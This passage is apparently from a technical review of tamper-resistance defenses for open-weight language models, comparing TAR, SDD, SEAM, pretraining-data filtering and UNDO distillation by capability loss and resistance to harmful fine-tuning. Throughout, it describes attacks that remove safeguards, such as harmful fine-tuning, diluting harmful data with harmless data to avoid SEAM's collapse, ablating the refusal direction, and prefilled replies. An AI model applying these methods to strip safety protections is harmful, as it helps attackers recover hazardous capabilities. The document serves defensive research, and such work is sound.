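Utility is a weighted average of MMLU (25%), AGIEval (25%) and MT-Bench (50%). MT-Bench has the most weight because it is the only one of the three that tests fluency. The undefended model scores 0, and a score of 1 would mean that the model guesses at random about biosecurity and has lost nothing else.

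With every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1, TAR's utility fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a loss of 0.38. Its biosecurity accuracy fell by 0.42, so

$$S = \frac{0.42 - 0.38}{0.70 - 0.25} \approx 0.09$$

the lowest score of the eight. Using only the two multiple-choice tests, with equal weights, the utility loss would be 0.10 and the score about 0.71. RMU with LAT would score 0.78 on the same basis. TAR would still be last, but it would look like a slightly weaker method instead of one that had ruined the model.

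TAR's MT-Bench score of 1.2 is much lower than the 5.3 that Qi and colleagues measured for the released v2 model. The table may describe a different model. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of each method at equal intervals during training, added v2 as a ninth TAR model, and reported the version of each method with the best unlearning score. But a model with v2's earlier scores would have had an unlearning score of roughly 0.6 and easily been selected. If v2 was among the candidates, its answers must have been far worse in these tests. The prompt could explain this, since v2 scored only 2.3 on MT-Bench without the opening token.

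The eight saved versions of each method could also show how capability changes during training. The main results give scores only for each method's best version, so they don't show whether TAR's fluency declined gradually or broke down at some point. Che and colleagues have published all 64 models they trained, so anyone with modest computing resources could plot capability against training length for all eight methods. These plots would partly fill the gap left by the TAR paper, which compares only two resistance weights.

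### Multiplying safety by capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a single score that a defense can't raise by wrecking the model. They fine-tune a model on biology text for 500 steps and test it at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety is one minus its accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. At each step *t* they multiply the two, and the tamper resistance integral adds up the products over the whole attack:

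$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\; dt$$

The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be averages per step rather than sums over 500 steps.

As a made-up example, suppose an undefended model scores 0.40 on safety and 0.65 on capability throughout an attack, while a heavily defended model scores 0.90 and 0.15. Averaging the two scores gives both models 0.525. Multiplying them gives the undefended model 0.26 and the defended model 0.135, about half as much, despite the defended model's much higher safety score.

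TAR came last of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. They report its integral as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, both lower than any other model's. They probably used the v2 biosecurity model, since their example configuration specifies it.

The TAR model's safety of 0.917 corresponds to a WMDP accuracy of about 8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A lack of biology knowledge can't explain accuracy below chance. The scoring software looks for a letter in the model's written answer, so many of the answers were probably unusable. That would also explain the model's capability of 14%, which is below chance on MMLU. Unusable answers raise the safety figure and lower the capability figure. Multiplying the two keeps such answers from improving the overall score, but capping safety at 0.75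 would be fairer still, because a model with no knowledge of the subject would reach that level by guessing.

The integral is less useful for ranking defenses that do little damage. The LAT version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 and undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. This gap of 0.005 is too small to be meaningful, because each benchmark had only 100 questions and changing the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by about 0.02. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model with no defense, scored higher than both at 0.334, because a model that never knew much about biosecurity gets a high safety score even without a defense.

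The score also mixes capability lost before release with capability lost during the attack. A model that works well at release and loses capability only under harmful fine-tuning could get the same score as one that performed poorly from the start. The first model is far better for ordinary users, and the measurement at step zero, before the attack begins, would show the difference.

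## Models designed to lose capability when attacked

The capability losses discussed so far exist before any attack, so they affect every user. Some developers also want a model to lose capability during an attack, which mostly hurts the attacker.

Measuring the loss during an attack properly takes four scores. Call the undefended model's score *U* before an attack and *U′* after it, and the defended model's scores *D* and *D′*. Capability loss, as before, is *U* − *D*. The extra loss that the defense causes during the attack is

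$$(D - D') - (U - U')$$

The second bracket is needed because harmful fine-tuning can make an undefended model somewhat worse too.

### TAR's general ability after an attack

Tamirisa and colleagues say in an appendix on limitations that when TAR keeps accuracy on the restricted subject low after an attack, retain accuracy is also low. They give no figures there. They add that in preliminary experiments, many of the other defenses kept retain accuracy high after attacks.

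TAR's resistance loss could plausibly reduce an attacked model's general capability, because it rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on biosecurity text, its predictions stayed close to uniform for about 200 steps. Its prediction loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, and a loss of 7 is equivalent to choosing among about 1,100 equally likely tokens. A model that predicts biology text this badly may well have trouble with other text.

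Tamirisa and colleagues accept this loss because the defender doesn't need the attacked model to work, while an attacker who wants a useful model has to preserve its capability. They acknowledge that benign users' fine-tuned models could also perform poorly if their data contain forget-set material, which could make TAR harder to use in practice.

This caveat is serious because much of TAR's biosecurity forget set was ordinary biology, so a company that fine-tuned the model on biology textbooks could cause the same collapse as an attacker. Checking the data is also hard, as the developers found with Magpie-Align. Harmless fine-tuning worked in their economics experiment, but economics is very different from the restricted subject.

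### Self-degraded defense

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) make collapse the goal, whereas in TAR it is a side effect. They argue that a model doesn't have to refuse harmful requests after an attack, as long as it can't follow them. A model that can't follow any instructions would meet this standard.

Self-degraded defense (SDD) uses about 8,000 harmful questions in 14 categories. Chen and colleagues pair each one with a good answer to some other question, such as a request for help with bullying a child online and a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They replace any answer whose meaning is too close to the question. Training is then ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs, with the loss

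$$L_{\text{SDD}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the harmful question, *y* is the irrelevant answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to each token. SDD has no simulated attack and no separate retain loss.

In theory, an attacker trains the model to prefer a harmful answer over the one it would otherwise give. An ordinary chat model would otherwise refuse, so the attack suppresses refusals. An SDD model would otherwise give a well-written answer about something else, so the attack should suppress good answers in general.

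The weak point in this argument is the step from harmful questions to all questions. An attack could make a model unlikely to give instructions for brewing coffee when asked about killing someone, without making it unlikely to give them when asked about coffee.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it doesn't fill this gap. They treat the attacked model as a weighted average of the original model and a second model that fits the harmful data nearly perfectly. Under the theorem, general accuracy can fall if the original model has more useful features and fewer misleading ones than the second model. This condition doesn't involve irrelevant answers, so an undefended chat model could also meet it.

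The proof has a mistake too. Its last inequality simplifies to

$$(1-p)(n_s^* + 2n_{so}^*) + \bar{n}_v + 2n_{vo}^* < 0$$

where *p* is a probability and each *n* is a number of features, so the left side can't be negative. The theorem can still be true for some values, but this step doesn't prove it.

### SDD's scores before and after an attack

Chen and colleagues tested SDD on Llama-2-7B, which has no chat training, and on Llama-2-7B-chat. They used MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of four-option elementary science questions. All scores are percentages.

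| State of the model | Llama-2-7B, MMLU | Llama-2-7B, OpenBookQA | Chat version, MMLU | Chat version, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.9 | 31.4 | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| SDD before an attack | 45.8 | 31.8 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| SDD after harmless fine-tuning | 45.9 | 32.6 | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 25.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 13.8 |

Harmful fine-tuning removed about 80% of the chat version's above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 96% of the other model's. The OpenBookQA scores fell well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something in the scoring must have favored wrong options. The software may have compared the probabilities of whole answers, which tends to favor short ones.

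The table doesn't include *U′*, the result for an undefended model after the same attack, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from SDD and how much from the attack. A general collapse is also doubtful because the SDD models that Hossain and colleagues attacked were still about as harmful as undefended ones. A model unable to follow instructions could hardly have been that harmful.

### SEAM and opposing gradients

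Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to create the link between harmful training and general ability directly. Their method, SEAM, uses the gradients of two prediction losses, *g*-harm for harmful answers and *g*-benign for harmless ones. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \cos(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{benign}})$$

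The unlearning term applies gradient ascent layer by layer to 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, with a logarithm to dampen it, as in RepNoise. The refusal term trains the model to predict refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same questions. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so minimizing it pushes them toward opposite directions. The harmless data are 4,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

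By the same approximation as for TAR's conflicting gradients, an attacker's training step of size η changes the loss on harmless text by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{benign}} \approx -\eta\, \lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{benign}}\rVert \cos(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{benign}})$$

If the cosine is negative, the model gets worse at harmless text as it gets better at harmful text. A similar conflict probably damages TAR models during their training, but with SEAM the damage happens later, when an attacker trains the model on harmful text.

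The approximation holds only near the released weights, and a long attack could move the model far enough that the gradients no longer conflict. The unlearning term is meant to lengthen the attack, so that the model goes through more of the damaging steps before it becomes harmful.

Minimizing the cosine also requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights change. The exact answer involves the Hessian *H*, a table with one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to compute for a model with billions of them. Wang and colleagues instead compute the gradient twice, the second time after a tiny shift ε in a chosen direction δ:

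$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

### SEAM's scores before and after an attack

The main experiments use Llama-2-7B-chat. General ability is the average score on MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where guessing would score roughly 25%. The attack fine-tunes the model for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples, and the post-attack figures are averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's score, here from 0 to 100.

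| Attack learning rate | Undefended, general ability (%) | Undefended, harmfulness | SEAM, general ability (%) | SEAM, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 | 5.0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.7 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.6 | 77.5 | 42.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.7 | 80.4 | 39.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 49.8 | 78.8 | 25.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.2 | 79.5 | 26.6 | 0.0 |

This table includes the control that SDD's lacks. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the extra loss from the defense is

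$$(50.8 - 25.8) - (51.6 - 49.8) = 23.2$$

points, or nearly everything the model could do beyond guessing. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the cosine term, attacks hardly changed its general ability. Together, these results are strong evidence that SEAM causes the collapse.

The printed samples fit the scores. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attacked model still writes fluent refusals, but at 1 × 10⁻⁴ it produces long strings of commas and words such as "the" and "to".

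An attack can still succeed before general ability collapses. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while general ability stays above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 met this standard. But when they defended Llama 3.2 3B and attacked it at 1 × 10⁻⁴, harmfulness reached 17.5 and general ability was still 40.4%.

They also tried to repair a collapsed model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, but the best result was only 25.8%, up from 24.5%. The difficulty of repair is a limited obstacle, because an attacker who ruins one copy can download the weights again.

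### When harmful data gets into harmless data

Wang and colleagues ran the kind of test needed in light of TAR's caveat, fine-tuning models on Alpaca with some BeaverTails examples mixed in, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With 20% harmful data, the SEAM model scored 50.8% on general ability, almost the same as before fine-tuning. At least under these conditions, a benign user with some contaminated data would probably not trigger the collapse.

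Attackers can use the same gap by adding harmless data to their own. This would avoid the collapse, leaving only SEAM's ordinary resistance to stop them. That resistance held in this test, but narrowly by Wang and colleagues' own standard. Harmfulness was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model.

### The cost before an attack

SDD shows no clear capability loss before an attack. Llama-2-7B gains 7 points on MMLU, probably because the training data contains well-written answers and the model had no earlier instruction training. A gain this large could hide some loss. A fairer baseline would be the same model trained on the same answers with their original questions. The training may also have changed the model very little, since SDD's learning rate is only 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of TAR's.

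A model trained with SDD to change the subject might give irrelevant answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. This is the most likely damage from SDD, and MMLU and OpenBookQA would miss it because they contain few such questions. A known drawback of SDD is that users who ask something harmful get an unrelated answer and no explanation. Chen and colleagues made a variant that states a refusal first.

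With SEAM, the loss of general capability depends heavily on the model. It was 0.8 points on Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues describe general ability as effectively preserved. Their results for four other models are less reassuring.

| Model | Undefended (%) | SEAM before an attack (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 3.8 |
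| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 6.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost about 17% of its above-chance accuracy. The learning rate alone can't explain the differences, because the Qwen models had twice the rate of the Llama 3 models and lost less.

All four benchmarks behind these averages can be scored without long written answers, and such tests can miss a lot of damage, as they did with the released TAR models. The only evidence from SEAM models' written replies is for Llama 2. On XSTest's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals fell from 24% to 16%, whereas RepNoise had increased refusals. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the SEAM model scored 17.3% and the undefended one 18.8%, but the fine-tuning could have repaired earlier damage. SEAM therefore seems unlikely to have broadly damaged Llama 2's writing, but there is no comparable test for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost the most.

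SEAM's training also suggests a cause of such losses. Without the refusal term, the model scored close to chance on general ability. With that term at a hundredth of its normal weight, it scored 48.5% before an attack. Refusals contain almost no science or general knowledge, so training on them can't have preserved that knowledge by repeating it. More likely, the refusal term kept the other two terms from pushing the model into a badly damaged state. If so, the loss without it was optimization damage.

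### Tampering without harmful fine-tuning

SDD and SEAM depend on the attacker training the model on harmful examples. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that edits the weights directly to remove the activation direction associated with refusal. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Further training on 500 more varied refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36%.

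*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tests a self-destructive version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with attacks that don't change its weights. One attack combines a malicious system prompt with a pre-written start to the model's reply, and another removes refusal from the activations. Harmful responses increased substantially across the safeguards in the study. The abstract gives no capability scores, so it doesn't show how much making a small model self-destructive reduces its capability before any attack.

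## Resistance from filtered pretraining data and from distillation

TAR, RepNoise, SDD and SEAM start from a finished model that already has the unwanted ability. A developer can instead filter the pretraining data to keep a model from learning that ability, or distill the model into a new one that doesn't inherit it. Both approaches need far more compute than TAR, so they aren't simple substitutes. They are still useful comparisons, because a model that resists relearning and does well at everything else would show that resistance doesn't require a broad capability loss.

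### Removing biology text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons from the training data. Their filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. This stage flagged about 8% of the web documents in the main training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps those that look harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

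The term list, which includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", is imprecise by itself. In tests it flagged 98% of the documents about restricted topics, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. More than a third of the test documents were about restricted topics. Such documents are much rarer on the web, so a larger share of what the list removes there must be harmless.

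Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture, about 30% of it academic. The filtered models trained on a little of their data more than once, to match the unfiltered model's token count. None of the models had chat training.

The table shows accuracy in percent. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The biosecurity column averages two versions of the WMDP biology test, which O'Brien and colleagues changed to make guessing from the answer options harder.

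| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 39.7 |
| List | List | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 29.9 |
| List | List and classifier | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 30.4 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 30.5 |
| List and classifier | List | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 31.0 |

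The strictest filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, or about 9% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy. When filtering used the classifier in the final stage, the loss was between 0.1 and 1 point. The two released TAR models lost about 25% of their above-chance accuracy.

Both models that used only the term list in the final stage scored 43.2% on MMLU, slightly less than the two that also used the classifier. Some of the small loss may therefore come from removing harmless scientific papers rather than dangerous material. Missing biology knowledge could also explain some of it, since four of MMLU's 57 subjects are closely related to the filtered material. But if the score covers the full test and weights every subject equally, those four scores would have to fall by about 24 points each, roughly to chance, to explain the whole drop.

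Differences of a point or two may also be chance, because there is only one training run per filter. LAMBADA scores vary by 7 points across the models, even though the benchmark has little to do with biology. Nearly all of the 1.8-point gain in average general score with the third row's filter comes from LAMBADA, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

Like RepNoise's main benchmarks, these tests don't require long written answers. This omission is less worrying here because the filtered models were trained only to predict ordinary text, and nothing in their training rewarded uniform predictions or noisy activations. They are therefore unlikely to produce the garbled writing of the TAR models.

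### Ten thousand steps of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout. By comparison, the TAR developers gave 500 steps as an example of an attacker's budget. The longer attack still took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

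They also applied circuit breaking (representation rerouting) to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training. These defenses and filtering had similarly minor effects on general capability and, before an attack, suppressed the biology knowledge about equally well. But under fine-tuning, the effect of filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it did not raise the filtered models' biosecurity scores.

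Resistance therefore differed by a factor of more than ten at roughly equal capability loss. The filtered models are good evidence that durable removal doesn't always damage a model, at least when the developer can train a model from scratch. Che and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods had left that question open.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR. They considered it compute-intensive and delicate, and pointed to its poor results in earlier tests. Their results therefore do not allow a direct comparison of the capability losses from TAR and from filtering.

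### What filtering can't show about TAR

The collateral damage explanation has two versions, and filtering provides evidence about only one. The first is that other subjects depend on the restricted knowledge, so a model without it must be worse at them. The filtered models are evidence against this, because they lack much of the knowledge but do about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The second is that a model that has already learned biology stores it in weights it also uses for other subjects, so removing it does damage that never learning it would avoid. Filtering can't test this version, which could still apply to TAR because TAR starts with a model that has already learned the material.

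The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training soon after the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and its MMLU score was 20 points above chance, compared with about 40 for the model that TAR started from. Filtering could harm a more capable model more, because more of its abilities might depend on the scientific text that a filter discards. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering.

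The compute requirements also differ greatly. One pretraining run on filtered data took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs, whereas TAR's adversarial stage runs for 750 steps on an existing model. To use filtering, a developer who already has a trained model would have to pretrain a new one.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for whole scientific or technical domains, but not for some narrower scientific topics or for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. Even the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. Their small capability loss is therefore a fair benchmark for knowledge restriction, but it provides little evidence about how much capability a model would lose in exchange for durable refusals.

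### Unlearning, damaging and imitating

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a student can copy a teacher's visible behavior without inheriting abilities that the teacher has merely suppressed.

They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two models' predictions almost matched in both languages, but it still relearned Korean quickly. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English model relearned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference in resistance can't have come from a difference in capability at release.

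Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper procedure, UNDO, which has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Damage a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking its weights and adding noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model.

The second step uses the mixture

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

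where *N* is a set of random weights of the kind used to start a new network, α is the noise share, from 0 to 1, and β is the size of the noise. With both at 1, nothing of the old model remains.

The name "noise" is slightly misleading, because most of the damage in this step comes from shrinking the weights. The main experiments use β = 0.1, so at α = 0.6 each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at only 6% of the scale normally used to initialize weights. Changing β affected resistance much less than changing α.

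### Paying for strength with compute

To see how the method scales, Lee and colleagues tried noise shares from 0.1 to 0.8 with five random seeds each. They used the Korean task and a second one, in which a 300-million-parameter model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. They measured resistance as

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}}{P_{\text{filter}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}}$$

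where each *P* is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. *R* is 0 if UNDO does no better than unlearning alone, and 1 if it does as well as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

Resistance and the compute needed for repair both rose with the noise share, α. On the Korean task, resistance increased roughly linearly with compute, and the gain was already noticeable at α = 0.2. On arithmetic, resistance increased little until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute.

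Retained performance stayed nearly level because distillation continued until the student reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or had gone through the training data once. A stronger setting therefore mostly meant longer distillation. With TAR, a higher resistance weight meant a larger loss of retain accuracy over the same number of training steps. UNDO's results suggest that at least some methods can increase resistance by using more compute instead of giving up capability. Because of the stopping rule, however, the results can't show how much capability would be lost at each noise share with a fixed amount of training.

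The 95% target also allows a moderate drop in capability. The original arithmetic model got 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems right, and the best teacher got 79.5%. A student that stopped at 95% of the teacher's score would get about 75.5%, a total drop of 12 percentage points, with 8 from unlearning and 4 from incomplete repair. For English, performance is measured by prediction loss, which is about 5. If the 5% tolerance applies to that number, the student's perplexity could be up to 28% higher than the teacher's.

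The student copies the teacher, so unlearning must preserve the teacher's other capabilities. The learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried for this step provide an example of optimization damage. Their main unlearning method, MaxEnt, pushes predictions on the forget set towards uniform, much as TAR's resistance loss does after a simulated attack. At a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵, ten steps of MaxEnt reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction was still 79.5%. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, accuracy on multiplication and division was similar, at 1.5%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction was only 4.5%. Both runs targeted the same capability, and the lower rate had already almost eliminated it, so the additional loss must have come mainly from the size of the updates.

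### RepNoise and a larger model

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO, with its noise share fixed at 0.6, to RepNoise, two plain unlearning methods, and SAM, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights barely affect its outputs. They plotted each method by how much performance it retained and how much of the unwanted ability came back.

Before relearning, even the plain unlearning methods kept the wanted ability and suppressed the unwanted one, but they deteriorated rapidly under attack. RepNoise and SAM also lost much of their protection as the attack grew from 40 to 500 steps. UNDO kept more of its protection and came close to matching perfect data filtering. For a given level of retained performance, it was the most resistant of the methods that didn't retrain on filtered data. However, these experiments used small models with very distinct targets, a setting far from the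 one RepNoise was designed for.

The advantage largely disappeared in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, the method shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. UNDO made unlearning more resistant, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and retained performance.

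Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the model was originally trained on. Shrinking every weight does the same harm whatever the forget set contains, so any MMLU loss from this step is optimization damage. More distillation should repair it, as it did in the small models, but the Gemma experiment doesn't test this.

### Why zero information doesn't guarantee resistance

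Filtering and distillation seem to work by leaving the unwanted information out of the weights, while RepNoise tries to erase it from the activations. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model without this information is not necessarily slow to relearn it. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, also led the work on RepNoise.

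Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help predict another. For filtering, it is measured between the harmful dataset and the trained weights, and for unlearning, between the correct answers and the model's internal representation. The proof concerns whether either quantity, measured at release, can guarantee a minimum number of fine-tuning steps before an attack succeeds. The attacker uses gradient descent and succeeds once the prediction loss falls below a chosen threshold. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class considered.

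A model with a single weight *a* is enough to refute such a guarantee. Its input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *x* itself, and the model outputs *ax*. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

with a gradient of −1 at *a* = 0. One gradient step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model is then always right. No rule based only on mutual information can therefore promise more than one step.

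This worst case works because the input already contains everything the task needs, so it doesn't show that real filtered models recover quickly. A large model that has never seen a hazardous paper may still be partly similar if it knows the general biology and chemistry from which the hazardous knowledge follows.

### A retest of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. An attention layer multiplies two sets of values, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by a number α (unrelated to UNDO's noise share) and dividing the key weights by the same number leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But the rescaling changes how far a gradient step moves the model, and so how fast an attack proceeds.

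They fine-tuned the models on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 other questions. The figures below come from three runs of each attack.

| Model | Median steps to 60% accuracy on the training questions | Final accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 225 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 125 | 54.0 |

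Rescaling the filtered model made it learn the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it learn them more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own.

This experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. An attacker would choose the fastest scaling for each model, but the table has no sped-up version of the unfiltered model, and that version might still have been well ahead. With 100 test questions, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 5 points. The attack trained on multiple-choice questions rather than the scientific papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, and it ran for a small fraction of their 10,000 steps.

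Learning to take multiple-choice tests may explain part of the recovery. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test, which is why they removed easily guessed questions from their own version. The filtered model scored no better than that after the attack (45.3%), so it could have learned a test-taking trick and hardly any biology. The rescaled model's 54% is harder to explain this way, but some of it may have the same cause.

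Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues are more cautious, saying that filtering and unlearning can still slow attacks in practice and that the theorem only rules out treating information removal as a guarantee. This weakens one argument for accepting a capability loss, because damaging a model further to erase more information might or might not make it more resistant. A developer has to attack the model to measure whether resistance has increased.

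The rescaled unfiltered model gives the same outputs as the original, so it loses no capability, yet it took 100 more steps to reach 60% accuracy under this attack. But rescaling would make a poor safeguard, because an attacker could reverse it with a single pass over the query and key weights.
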